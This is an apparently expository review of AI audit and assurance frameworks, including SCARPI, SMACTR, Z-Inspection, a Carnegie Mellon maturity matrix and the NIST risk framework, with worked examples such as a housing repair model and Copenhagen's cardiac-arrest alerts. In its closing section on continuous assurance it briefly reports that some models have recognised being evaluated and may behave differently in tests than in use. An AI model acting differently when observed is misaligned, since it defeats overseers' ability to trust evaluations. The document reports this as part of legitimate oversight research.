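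IT auditors normally plan around a catalogue of known risks, but such a catalogue is hard to find for machine learning. Benbouzid and colleagues instead used the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a set of self-assessment questions built on the European expert group's seven requirements. They linked each question to steps in the life cycle and stored the links in a database. An auditor who selects "user experience", for example, gets questions about whether users understand the system's decisions and have suitable training material. Organisations with similar life cycles can share what they learn about the risks of each step.

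Fieldwork begins with evidence that developers disclose in datasheets and model cards, and evidence that the auditor gathers by experimenting on the model or looking in the database. The auditor can use the gathered evidence to check whether the developers' disclosures are true.

The auditor then runs compliance tests, which compare the system with its own specification. The choice of metric needs scrutiny, because developers can measure a model's quality in more than 20 ways, many of which contradict each other. Compliance tests also cannot expose anything the specification left out. Auditors who suspect an omission can design custom tests, though this makes their results harder to compare with other audits. For example, the repair model would have passed a compliance test against an overall limit, and only a custom test by language group would have exposed its fault.

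In the reporting phase, the auditor also decides what will trigger the next audit. The trigger could be a date or an event, such as the system's use in a new social setting or a build-up of complaints. The auditor has to make sure that the organisation carries out the recommended measures before the next audit. Developers can also install tests that run during normal use. For example, a test could compute a fairness measure after every batch of decisions and record it only if it falls below 95 per cent. This gives the next auditor some evidence from the time between audits.

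### What the pilots found

Benbouzid and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One, which was almost ready for the market, recommends settings for a complex safety component and ranks them by expected performance. An engineer then chooses one and applies it by hand. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead developer and the lead user interface designer. They left out data management because the company had already examined it closely.

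The auditors found no privacy problem that needed action. They were more concerned that engineers might trust the top recommendation too readily, since the screen did not clearly show how uncertain it was and the software did not record what the engineers chose. They recommended logging the choices and checking them afterwards, or running trials with the list shuffled. If engineers still picked whatever came first, they would be relying on the ranking more than on their own judgement. The auditors also asked for written limits on acceptable performance and for adversarial tests of unusual conditions.

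These findings are useful, but the audit was less thorough than it sounds. Benbouzid and colleagues list model management among the areas they emphasised, yet all five entries on the model in their life-cycle record are "not known", including those on its specification, training and validation. Across the whole record, 9 of 25 entries are "not known". The context is also recorded as "non-safety critical", although the system calibrates a safety component. An auditor would have to resolve that contradiction before rating the severity of any failure.

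The other pilot examined the vision module of GARMI, a research robot that helps older people at home. During a rehabilitation exercise, the module analyses the person's face, and the robot stops if the expression suggests pain. The audit took place early in the project, when there was a substantial ethical analysis but not yet enough documentation of the data and models to audit. The auditors recommended documentation templates and told the project to show that it complied with data protection law, since the cameras record faces, gestures and body shape. They postponed assessing fairness until a later round, which was reasonable for a prototype. That round would be important, because a model that misses pain in some people's faces could let the robot continue an exercise that hurts them.

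The pilots suggest that the timing of an audit matters. In the calibration project, some of the original data and models were no longer accessible, and in the GARMI project much of the evidence did not exist yet. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should start early and return, and that late audits increase the cost of compliance. The argument is convincing, though they give no cost figures. They also propose colouring in the life cycle steps that an audit has covered, as a rough measure of its completeness. Their definition of yellow is inconsistent, since the text uses it for irrelevant steps but the captions use it for steps that were "expected but missing", which is a much worse result.

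Neither pilot included a second audit. They show that a single audit is feasible, but not whether the companies followed the recommendations or whether a second audit would find anything new.

### The four phases of SCARPI

In *Keeping AI in Check*, Brackmann puts more emphasis on what happens after the findings. His procedure, SCARPI, concentrates on bias and fairness and is named after its four phases: Define Scope, Collect and Assess, Reflect and Plan, and Implement. The documents from each phase are the input to the next.

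| Phase | Inputs | Work | Main artefacts | Links that Brackmann draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Define Scope | Laws, ethical principles, industry trends, and warnings from users, researchers or journalists | Set objectives, criteria, methods, team and timetable | Written audit scope | ISO 19011 on setting up an audit programme; COBIT for risks and legal obligations |
| Collect and Assess | The scope; interviews, data and model outputs | Compare the evidence with the criteria and trace the source of any bias | Audit findings | No specific clause or objective |
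| Reflect and Plan | The findings | Draw conclusions, rank the risks and set the threshold for unacceptable risk | Mitigation plan; algorithmic design history file (ADHF), borrowed from SMACTR | ISO 19011 on audit conclusions; COBIT objective APO02; a proposed objective, BAI12 |
| Implement | The mitigation plan | Change the data, the training or the outputs | Record of changes and new problems; afterwards, a Public Transparency Statement | The "act" step of PDCA; follow-up in ISO 19011; COBIT objective DSS06 |

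For the repair model, a tenants' representative would join the team in the first phase. In the second, the developers would explain how they chose the training data, and tenants would explain how they describe a leak. In the third, the team would produce the plan to collect more second-language messages, and in the fourth, the engineers would retrain the model.

SCARPI allows two versions of its documents because outsiders want openness and companies want to protect trade secrets. The organisation keeps the internal version confidential and puts the external one in a shared repository. The external version of the ADHF, called the Public Transparency Statement, can include the developers' account of how the system behaves, the methods they used to validate it, changes in its fairness metrics over time, and biases they are still investigating. The housing association could publish its miss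 rate for each language group before and after retraining and keep the tenants' messages private. It could also leave out an embarrassing result, since Brackmann provides no independent check that the two versions agree.

Corrections can cause new problems. For instance, the retrained repair model might send more dripping taps to the urgent queue. SCARPI's ordinary rule is to document such side effects and leave them for the next audit, because the team does not yet know how serious they are.

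If the team instead finds a critical failure that breaches the threshold, such as unlawful discrimination or a harm to safety, the organisation must halt the affected deployment or return to an earlier version. A designated body, such as an internal ethics board or senior management, has the power to order this. A new audit cycle begins at once, and the system must go through it before redeployment. This gives the audit a practical consequence that SMACTR lacks, since SMACTR's auditors can only advise managers.

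The rule depends on the threshold, and Brackmann does not supply one. He refers organisations to the European ethics guidelines and to guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. He also places the decision in the third phase, after the team has seen the findings. As with SMACTR, setting the threshold during scoping would be safer. The team would then also know what to do if it found a dangerous fault while still collecting evidence.

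### How far SCARPI fits into COBIT and PDCA

ISACA's COBIT is a framework for governing all of an organisation's information and technology, including what lies outside the IT department. The current version, COBIT 2019, has 40 objectives in five domains: direction and oversight, planning, building or buying systems, running them, and monitoring the results. Brackmann argues that ISO 19011 offers a sound audit sequence but is too general for AI, while COBIT offers objectives and ways to assess risk but little guidance on carrying them out. Combining the two is sensible, particularly for a company whose auditors already use both.

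The specific links are weaker. BAI12, "Managed Black Box", suits the ADHF well because it would require an organisation to document its AI systems thoroughly and have several people who understand each one. However, it is a proposed addition to COBIT, not part of it. *I&T Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Marketing* (Witt, Wolanske and Merhout, 2021) proposed it. APO02 concerns strategy, and the paper's expanded version covers whether the use of AI fits the business strategy and the organisation's commitments, which is only loosely related to a plan to reduce bias. Another of the paper's proposals, on monitoring a system's effects on groups such as minorities and disabled people, looks like a closer match.

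Brackmann also gives DSS06 the title "Manage Service Delivery and Support", but World Of Taxonomy's *DSS06*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards, gives it as "Managed Business Process Controls". The mistake is easy to correct, but an IT auditor who looked up the objective would find requirements for business process controls and would have to work out how they relate to retraining a model. ISACA's own white paper on using COBIT to govern AI systems throughout their life cycle may give organisations a firmer starting point.

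The link to PDCA also leaves SCARPI without a separate test of the corrections. The Implement phase includes both the managers' corrections and the auditors' follow-up, which combines the management cycle with the audit cycle. This prevents anyone from finishing the audit and forgetting the corrections, but the organisation publishes its transparency statement after a "successful" implementation that no separate test has confirmed. The association would need to add a test of the retrained model on new messages, preferably by someone who did not retrain it.

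### The frameworks compared by phase

The procedures divide the work at different points, which makes their stage names a poor guide to what they cover.

| Task | Clark's CRISP-DM outline | Pragmatic auditing | SCARPI | SMACTR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Business understanding | Planning, using the life-cycle map and ALTAI questions | Define Scope | Scoping, with a ranking of possible failures in Mapping |
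| Evidence | All six stages, plus tests with invented cases | Fieldwork and documentation | Collect and Assess | Mapping, Artifact Collection and Testing |
| Judgement | Mainly Evaluation | Fieldwork for test results, Reporting for recommendations | Findings in Collect and Assess, conclusions in Reflect and Plan | Risk ratings in Testing, comparison with principles in Reflection |
| Correction | No stage | Recommendations in Reporting, which the organisation carries out | Planned in Reflect and Plan, made in Implement | Joint remediation plan in Reflection, with no stage for carrying it out |
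| Follow-up | No stage | Measures in place before the next audit, which a date or event triggers | The next cycle, which starts at once after a critical failure | Further testing after launch, with no timetable |

SMACTR has the most detailed instructions for gathering evidence, with three of its five stages devoted largely to that. SCARPI is the only one of the four frameworks with a phase for making corrections. A company could reasonably use SMACTR's failure analysis and tests in SCARPI's second phase, and take the triggers for the next audit from *Pragmatic auditing*.

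### SCARPI's claimed advances over SMACTR

Brackmann claims that SCARPI improves on SMACTR by connecting the audit to IT governance, involving people inside and outside the organisation throughout, and auditing continuously.

The connection to governance is new in that SMACTR does not mention COBIT or ISO 19011. However, Raji and colleagues do cite the Institute of Internal Auditors' standard on gathering evidence, and they suggest placing the ethical audit within a company's existing quality assurance work. SCARPI names more places where an audit could connect to existing governance, but it does not specify which existing records an auditor can reuse or which committee should receive each document, so an organisation would have to do most of the integration itself.

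Brackmann's criticism that SMACTR fails to account for diverse stakeholder groups is too harsh, since SMACTR's ethical review is supposed to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups. SCARPI does go further by using outsiders' views as evidence in the second phase and publishing a statement at the end. But it does not explain how to choose the outsiders or what happens if they object to the company's conclusions.

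The claim about continuity is the strongest. SMACTR is mainly a procedure for one launch, with some testing afterwards, whereas SCARPI repeats the whole audit. But SCARPI is continuous only in that one audit follows another. Brackmann sets no interval between audits and, apart from critical failures, doesn't list the changes that should start a new one. A slow cycle would lag behind frequent retraining. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) treats this as a general difficulty for periodic audits of systems that learn and adapt. ISACA's *Why ITAF 5 Matters* says the new framework encourages auditors to run recurring checks between their visits.

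Brackmann also says that no existing framework combines a continuous process with IT governance and meaningful stakeholder participation. He does not cite *Pragmatic auditing*, which had already adapted ISACA's phases into a repeating audit. *Pragmatic auditing* gives outsiders a smaller role than SCARPI does, so his claim may still hold with respect to participation, but the gap he set out to fill was narrower than he suggests.

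### What a trial of SCARPI would have to measure

Brackmann derived SCARPI from a literature review. He searched three academic databases and kept 57 peer-reviewed papers that were in English, were available in full, and either offered guidance on auditing or fair development or compared audit frameworks. The review gives SCARPI a reasonable basis in what researchers recommend, but Brackmann acknowledges that no organisation has yet tried it. He proposes case studies in companies that already use COBIT.

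A case study that only asked whether staff liked the procedure would not settle much. A useful trial would run for at least two full cycles, since a single cycle could not test the benefit of repetition, and would measure several things:

- Faults found. Researchers could plant known faults in a test copy of a system and count how many a SCARPI team detects, compared with a team using SMACTR or the company's usual audit. Two SCARPI teams working separately would show how far the result depends on the auditors.
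- Effect of the corrections. The team would measure error rates for each group on new data, in samples large enough to test the limit, and look for groups whose results had got worse.
- Speed and cost. The main figures are staff hours and the time from a model's release to the audit conclusions, set against the time between releases.
- Integration. Researchers could count how many existing IT records the auditors reused and how many they had to duplicate.
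- Outside participation. The record should show which findings came only from outsiders and whether any of them changed the mitigation plan.
- The halt rule. A drill with an invented critical failure would show how long the designated body took to stop the system, and whether it was willing to do so when stopping was expensive.
- The public statement. An independent reader with access to both versions could check whether the external one left out anything important that was not a trade secret.

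Companies that already use COBIT are the obvious place to begin trials, because they can test the audit's integration with IT governance. At least one trial should take place at a company that doesn't use COBIT, though, because a company with mature IT governance might correct its models well under almost any audit procedure.

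## Assessment by independent outsiders

SCARPI gives tenants and other outsiders a place on the audit team, but the organisation still decides what to do with their views. In other frameworks, people who did not build the system judge it, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. These assessors know the system much less well than its developers do, so they need a method for judging it. In a framework from Carnegie Mellon University in the US, they grade the system against written descriptions of good and bad practice. In Z-Inspection, which an international group of researchers developed, experts from many fields discuss the system until they agree on its ethical problems.

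### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed the framework for people who already work in AI auditing or governance. An assessment has five steps:

1. Identify people for six roles. Leaders set the organisation's goals, designers turn a business problem into a technical one, and developers prepare the data and train the model. Deployers test the system in its setting and fit it into existing work. End-users act on its output, and impacted communities live with the results. One person can fill several roles.
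2. Interview these people about the whole life cycle, from the decision that a problem needs AI to monitoring after launch.
3. Collect artefacts, including the data, source code, models and documents from each stage.
4. Score the process and the outcomes separately on a maturity matrix.
5. Give the system one of four overall grades and write a report with recommendations.

For the repair model, the dispatchers would be end-users and the tenants an impacted community. Every interviewee answers some general questions, such as who should be responsible for the key decisions at each stage. The assessor might then ask leaders which alternatives to AI they considered, developers how they handled missing data, and deployers how they would know when to go back to an earlier version. A grid of roles against stages helps the assessor decide whom to question closely on which topics. Kim and colleagues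 leave its cells blank because responsibilities may differ between AI systems.

One account distinguishes assurance from auditing in three ways. In this account, auditors concentrate on a system's outcomes, usually arrive after deployment, and look for failures to comply. Assurance providers also examine the process behind the outcomes, work throughout the life cycle, and help the organisation improve.

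Kim and colleagues' "assurance" differs from an audit more in attitude than in method. SMACTR's auditors also examine the process before launch and help write the remediation plan, and certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 spend most of their time on process. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers call work like theirs an "audit", and their procedure meets the usual definition of one. They chose "assurance" partly because it suggests something voluntary and constructive. The term may still be useful if managers speak more freely to someone who has come to help.

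The framework also uses "third-party" more loosely than ISO does. The term covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so an employee from another department could qualify. But the framework's report template requires the assessors to be independent of the organisation.

### The maturity matrix and the final grade

A maturity matrix describes several levels of practice for each topic it covers, so an organisation can see where it stands and what the next level requires. Kim and colleagues use four levels: Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. Their report template lists 41 topics in five groups of life-cycle stages. Each topic is scored separately for process and outcome, which makes 82 ratings. The process scores are based on the interviews and the outcome scores on the artefacts.

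The table paraphrases the entries for organisational feasibility, which concerns how well the system fits the way people already work.

| Level | Process | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Lagging | The team has not considered how people do the task now or how the system would fit in | The existing way of working is better on every relevant point |
| 2. Basic | The team has looked at current work and begun to study best practices or the business model, but may lack approval for its plan | The system matches some best practices, forces major changes and fits the business poorly |
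| 3. Intermediate | The team has approval for how the system will fit in or change the work, but could still consult more people or documents | The system matches most best practices and, despite major changes, fits the business overall |
| 4. Industry-Leading | The team has considered the matter and has approval, with no gap noted | The system matches best practices and fits the business |

The ratings for process and outcome can differ. The housing association could buy the repair model without asking how dispatchers sort messages, and find that it happens to suit them anyway. The association would be rated Lagging for process and perhaps Industry-Leading for outcome, and its managers would learn from the two ratings that their next purchase might go worse.

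Some levels are easier to tell apart than others. An assessor can check whether the plan has been approved, which helps to separate Basic from Intermediate. Intermediate and Industry-Leading differ mainly in whether the assessor sees "some room for improvement", and two careful people could easily disagree about that.

The assessor combines the ratings within each group of stages as follows.

| Grade | Meaning | When the assessor gives it |
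| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Inadequate access to evaluate the system | Missing access prevents the assessor from rating any one topic |
| 2 | Below the baseline that the industry expects | Any rating is Lagging |
| 3 | Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice | The lowest rating is Basic |
| 4 | Meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards | Every rating is Intermediate or better |

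The overall grade is the lowest of the five group grades. Suppose the repair model gets a 4 for each of purpose, data, modelling and testing, but a 2 for deployment and monitoring because the association has no plan for switching the model off when it causes harm. The model's overall grade is then 2.

This rule prevents good results from hiding a bad one, but 82 ratings give a system many chances to fail. If each rating had a 1-in-20 chance of being Lagging, independently of the others, more than 98 per cent of systems would get no higher than grade 2. Real ratings are not independent, but most organisations would probably still have a weakness somewhere. The rule also gives all topics equal weight, so poor records of the modelling stage lower the grade as much as the missing plan for switching the model off. Readers should therefore check the full set of ratings, which the report includes.

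The grading also lets an organisation with an embarrassing result withhold the evidence and receive grade 1, which some readers might find less damaging than a 2. A system can also get the top grade without being Industry-Leading in anything. For purpose and goals, the Intermediate level describes a team that has not set priorities among its goals or considered the trade-offs between them. A team could therefore earn grade 4 without having decided, for example, how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more gas leak.

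### Early tests of the framework

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a tool that a private company had used to tag business documents for faster processing, but had since decommissioned. The researchers interviewed four employees, who between them had been leaders, designers, developers and deployers. The other system helps a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three end-users.

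The interviews about the tagging tool revealed problems from the start of the project. A leader said the company had wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the employees whose daily work it was meant to support, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". Those employees received the tool poorly in testing, and the company never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people's lives but had no way to get concrete information.

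Staff turnover made both cases harder to reconstruct. The leader interviewed about the tagging tool had joined after the decision to build it, and three successive teams had worked on the housing model. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can afford only one assessment, it should come early, when the people who made the decisions are still there and changes cost less. The tagging tool case supports this, since a few conversations with the intended users might have saved the cost of building it.

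Some interviewees found the questions difficult. One end-user at the housing agency felt that the questions were too far from how they usually think to answer usefully, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. The researchers did not interview anyone in need of housing, although this group had the most at stake.

They also presented the framework to six experts from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit organisation. Most considered it comprehensive and easy to learn, and one liked that it covered both process and outcomes. Their criticisms were more specific:

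- One expert repeatedly called the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.
- Companies that build on another firm's model need an extra role for the people who integrate it, and some life-cycle stages may not apply to them.
- Development often returns to earlier stages, which a sequence of stages does not capture well.
- Different assessors might reach different judgements, and mistakes could be serious in a high-risk system.
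- Companies have little incentive to take part. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation that he or she had worked with accepting an outside assessment.

Participants also worried about the time and money involved, and suggested reserving the procedure for high-risk systems or replacing some interviews with emails.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory because they wanted to learn whether people could use the framework and whether it revealed problems. They did not try to show that it improves AI systems, which would take a study over several years comparing systems from organisations that followed the recommendations with other systems.

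The evidence is limited even for the more modest aim. The researchers used interviews about the tagging tool to help design the matrix and then applied the matrix to the same tool, so only the housing case tested a finished version. They collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they had almost none of the evidence that the outcome scores require. An assessor with the same gaps in evidence would have to give grade 1. The experts judged the framework after a presentation of about ten minutes, without using it. The problems found in both cases are real, but candid interviews without a matrix might have found them too. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, provided part of the funding, which is another reason for other teams to test the framework.

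### How Z-Inspection works

Z-Inspection began in late 2018 as a university project to apply the European expert group's ethics guidelines to a real AI system. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann et al., 2023) recounts that the computer scientists who started it could examine the technology but not judge the medical questions or the ethical consequences. So they invited people who could, and the project grew into a network of volunteers. Neither the network nor its volunteers take money from the organisations they assess.

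The process has three phases: set-up, assess and resolve. During set-up, the team finds out who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. It agrees how to handle trade secrets and which parts of the system and its surroundings to examine. It also recruits experts in technology, law, ethics and the field where the system is used, and representatives of the users and of the people the system affects.

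In the assess phase, the team writes socio-technical scenarios, which describe who uses the system, what each person expects from it and what could go wrong. The system's owners present it in workshops and answer questions. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tend to control how the system is portrayed, even when they know little about its wider effects. The team therefore asks the owners for precise claims that evidence can confirm or refute, and may arrange these in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence.

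The experts then divide into working groups by background, such as doctors or machine-learning specialists. Each group lists the problems it sees before reading what the others have written, so that one confident speaker cannot sway everybody. The groups first describe problems in their own words. To help people with no training in ethics, the team provides a catalogue of eight common tensions between values, which Whittlestone and co-authors compiled in 2019. These include accuracy against fairness, privacy against transparency, and convenience against dignity.

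The team sorts the tensions into three kinds, which lead to different recommendations in the resolve phase:

- A true dilemma would face any AI system that tackled the same problem. The owners should acknowledge it openly and justify the trade-off they have chosen.
- A dilemma in practice comes from the features of this particular system. The owners may be able to reduce it, for example with more data or further tests.
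- A false dilemma disappears once someone finds an option that satisfies both values. The team recommends that option.

The groups also map each problem to one or more of the seven EU requirements for trustworthy AI. In an assessment of software that scores lung damage, for example, the experts complained that doctors could not easily trace a score back to the X-ray. They mapped this problem to human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. Members of every group then merge the lists into a final version by consensus. The mapping gives a radiologist and a lawyer a common vocabulary. The team could also use another body's requirements instead, such as UNESCO's.

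### The Copenhagen emergency calls

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes an assessment of a system used in Copenhagen to detect cardiac arrests during emergency calls. When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by about 10 per cent for every minute without resuscitation. The city's dispatchers were failing to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests during the call, and so could not tell those callers to start chest compressions. Researchers at the emergency service worked with a start-up on a model that transcribes calls and alerts the dispatcher when the words suggest a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher can ignore the alert. The service began using the system in autumn 2020.

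The assessors excluded the start-up from the team because of its commercial interest. About 30 people took part in the assess phase, including philosophers, doctors, lawyers and engineers. The researcher who led the project at the emergency service worked with them and became a co-author of the paper. Zicari and colleagues call the team independent but the exercise a self-assessment. "Joint assessment" might be the most accurate term, since outsiders provided the criticism and an insider supplied much of the evidence.

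The team used figures from two earlier studies by the emergency service's researchers, who had run the model on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests. The model took a median of 44 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest, against 54 seconds for the dispatchers, and it detected a larger share of them. It also raised more false alarms. Of the calls it flagged as cardiac arrests, 20.9 per cent were correct, compared with 33.0 per cent for the dispatchers.

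The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 5,242 calls to see whether the alerts helped. The model again detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but dispatchers who saw the alerts did not recognise significantly more than those who didn't. The assessors obtained anonymised data from the trial and reproduced this result. They could not examine the model itself because it belonged to the start-up and they had not signed a confidentiality agreement.

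The discussion centred on the trial result. The dispatchers may have distrusted the model or learned to ignore it after so many false alarms, or the alert may have been too easy to overlook. These were only hypotheses, and the assessors would have needed to observe dispatchers at work to choose between them. A technology-oriented audit of the model alone would have found an improvement in detection, whereas the scenarios led the assessors to consider the people who had to act on it.

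Four working groups produced a final list of ten issues and nine tensions. The table paraphrases six of the issues.

| Issue | EU requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody has settled whether dispatchers should defer to an alert | Human agency and oversight |
| False alarms could take ambulances away from other patients | Technical robustness and safety |
| It is unclear who can see information that identifies the caller | Privacy and data governance |
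| Dispatchers cannot see why the model raised an alert | Transparency |
| The training calls may cover too few languages and accents | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| The system's benefit to the people involved is unclear | Societal and environmental well-being |

The consolidation lost some information. The paper discusses at length who would be liable for a death after a mistaken decision, but none of the ten issues maps to accountability. The final list also includes the criticism that the service did not involve dispatchers in the system's design, although an earlier passage describes workshops in which they helped design the alert. The team may have meant the rest of the system, but an owner could use this discrepancy to dismiss the whole finding.

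The most difficult tension was between accuracy and the dispatchers' autonomy. Since the model detected more cardiac arrests, requiring dispatchers to follow every alert might save lives. It would also take away their control, lead to chest compressions on people who did not need them and use more ambulances. The team classed this and seven other tensions as true dilemmas, one as a dilemma in practice and none as a false dilemma.

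At least one of those classifications is doubtful. The team treated accuracy against fairness as a true dilemma because the model might work well on average but badly for minorities. The team attributed this risk to training data that came only from calls in Danish. Adding calls in other languages and accents could make the model both fairer and more accurate, just as more second-language messages could improve the repair model. By the team's own definitions, the conflict sounds more like a dilemma in practice. The label matters because a system's owners should try to fix a dilemma in practice, rather than just explain their trade-off as they would for a true dilemma.

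Zicari and colleagues published the case before they had verified the owners' claims or written their final recommendations. They did call for a data protection impact assessment, a firm decision on how to balance missed cases against false alarms, and a tool to show dispatchers when to rely on the model. They also noted that dispatchers receive no structured feedback from ambulance crews. These suggestions are sensible, but they have no deadlines, and the paper does not specify how much benefit a system must show before a service should use it. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) later examined one of the issues, explainability, from the point of view of the technology, its users and its role in decisions.

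### Lessons from practice and later cases

By 2023 the network had assessed five systems: the Copenhagen model, a tool to predict heart disease, another to help dermatologists judge skin lesions, the lung-scoring software and a satellite system that monitors heathland. Vetter and colleagues, who had taken part themselves, kept only changes to the process that proved useful in at least one further assessment.

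An assessment team can be too large. More than 40 experts assessed the lung-scoring software, which OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes as estimating the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and they found over 50 issues. The working groups used different jargon and assigned similar problems to quite different requirements, so nobody could merge the lists by hand. The team had to write software to group similar descriptions before people could discuss them. Vetter and colleagues now recommend 10 to 20 experts. Their model team of 15 includes two ethicists and two lawyers but no representative of the people the system affects. They also propose a working group for such people, which an organisation that copied the list would leave empty.

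They also advise recruiting experts from all the necessary fields at the start, because experts who join late can upset the balance of views. Mapping problems to the seven requirements worked better than mapping them to the EU's four principles, which were too broad, or to the sub-requirements, which gave people too many options. Disagreement between experts can be useful. In the skin-lesion project, two well-supported but opposing medical opinions led the developers to reconsider the main goal of their tool. This is Vetter and colleagues' clearest example of an assessment changing a system.

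Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the process has serious limits. Unpaid experts contribute unevenly, and the network could not find enough qualified people for code reviews, security reviews or red-teaming. The owners can withhold information or ignore the advice, and it is still unclear how to persuade them to act. Vetter and colleagues compare the process to scientific peer review, in which experts give non-binding recommendations. The comparison is apt, except that the network has no power to stop a launch as a journal can reject a paper.

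The heathland project brought the process into government. According to the OECD, the Dutch province of Fryslân, a group of government IT specialists and the network worked on it from May 2022 to January 2023. They combined Z-Inspection with an assessment of fundamental rights and published the results so that other public bodies could learn from them.

Recent work has moved the process closer to development and regulation. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) used it in South Korea while researchers were designing a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic risk scores, and considered AI legislation such as the country's AI Basic Act. Experts can change a design more easily at that stage, but having helped design the tool, they could not later audit it independently. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) recommends the process as groundwork for the Act's more administrative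 requirements. It states that earlier assessments increased stakeholders' trust, but the work it cites for this comes from the network's founder. Vetter and colleagues themselves consider capAI better suited to checking legal compliance.

### Graded criteria and deliberation compared

| | Carnegie Mellon framework | Z-Inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | Set questions, described levels and fixed grading rules | A common sequence of steps, but the issues depend on who takes part |
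| Cost | Interviews of one to two hours each, plus work on the artefacts | Several workshops with 10 to 20 experts, so far unpaid |
| Value conflicts | Ratings for whether the team considered them | A description and classification of each conflict |
| Result for the organisation | A grade, a profile of ratings and the next step for each weakness | A list of issues, tensions and recommendations, with no grade |

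The Carnegie Mellon framework should be easier to repeat, since a new assessor can return a year later with the same matrix and see which ratings have changed. But nobody has reported whether two teams would give the same system the same grade. Two of Kim's co-authors agreed substantially when they separately identified themes in three interview transcripts, but that is a different and probably easier task. Vetter and colleagues regard differences between experts in Z-Inspection as a strength. These differences help find problems, but they make it hard to tell whether a shorter list of issues next year means a better system or a different team.

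Neither group reports a full cost. The seven interviews about the housing model took between 7 and 14 hours, not counting preparation and analysis. A complete assessment would also require someone to examine the data and code, and Kim and colleagues would ideally repeat it after every stage of the life cycle. For the Copenhagen case, the four workshops behind *To explain or not to explain?* had 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants, not counting the working groups' own meetings. Z-Inspection would probably be the more expensive of the two for an organisation that had to pay those experts. Mökander considers Z-Inspection's structured process for bringing different experts to an agreement a key feature, but this process also makes it slow.

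Z-Inspection handles conflicts between values much better than the matrix does. An assessor using the matrix can record that Copenhagen's managers considered both missed cardiac arrests and false alarms, but its levels do not help the assessor judge whether they struck the right balance. A Z-Inspection team asks who gains and who loses from that balance, and it can question whether the service should use AI for the task at all. The team cannot settle the matter either, and its consensus has no democratic authority over the people of Copenhagen. But the process makes the managers defend a choice they might otherwise have left to the engineers.

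Managers will probably find the matrix easier to act on, because they can see what to improve from the description of the next level. But they could also learn to write documents that match the descriptions without changing much else, and Kim and colleagues do worry about compliance for show. Z-Inspection's findings are harder to anticipate and more specific to the system, but they can leave managers with many concerns and no order of priority.

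The two procedures could work well in sequence. During design, a small group of outside experts could identify the conflicts between values, and the organisation could decide on its trade-offs and set limits such as 2 missed urgent messages in 100. Neither procedure supplies such limits. Different assessors could use the matrix at later stages, with the limits as additional criteria, to check whether the organisation had kept to its decisions.

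## Continuous assurance of systems that change

An outside assessment describes a system as it was when the assessors saw it. Suppose the housing association replaces its repair model with an assistant built on a supplier's language model, and staff write a prompt with instructions for sorting messages. In a single week, the supplier switches to a new version of its model, a manager adds an instruction to classify fewer messages as urgent because the plumbers are overworked, and the IT department lets the assistant book plumbers by itself. Each change takes a few minutes, and any of them could introduce a fault that assessors could not have found a month earlier.

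A certificate for the association's management system would still be valid after that week, but it would not be evidence that the assistant still recognises a gas leak. Advocates of continuous assurance therefore want organisations to renew their evidence while a system is running, on a schedule and after each change.

Evidence can also go out of date when the system has not changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that developers mostly test models in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Some models have recognised that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

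Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that there are too few auditors to review every AI agent, because organisations can run hundreds of agents, some of which exist only for seconds. They want AI auditors to follow cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to "posture management", in which software constantly compares data from security controls with set thresholds.

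### The NIST framework and its test cycle

Most designs for continuous assurance borrow from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the agency released in January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern. The organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will tolerate. This work supports the other three functions and never stops.
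- Map. It establishes what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. It should then know enough for a first decision on whether to build or use the system at all.
- Measure. It tests the system for the risks it has mapped, before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- Manage. It acts on the measurements, for example by recalibrating the system, reducing its impact or withdrawing it.

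The functions resemble plan-do-check-act, but NIST does not prescribe a fixed order. Once governance is in place, most users would start with mapping and then move back and forth between the functions as the system and its setting change.

The measure function includes a cycle of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In the usual engineering sense, testing means running the system, evaluation means interpreting the results, verification means comparing those results with the specification, and validation means establishing whether the system does its job in real use. The repair assistant could pass verification by missing only 1 in 100 urgent messages, but it would still fail validation if it raised so many false alarms that dispatchers stopped looking at the urgent queue.

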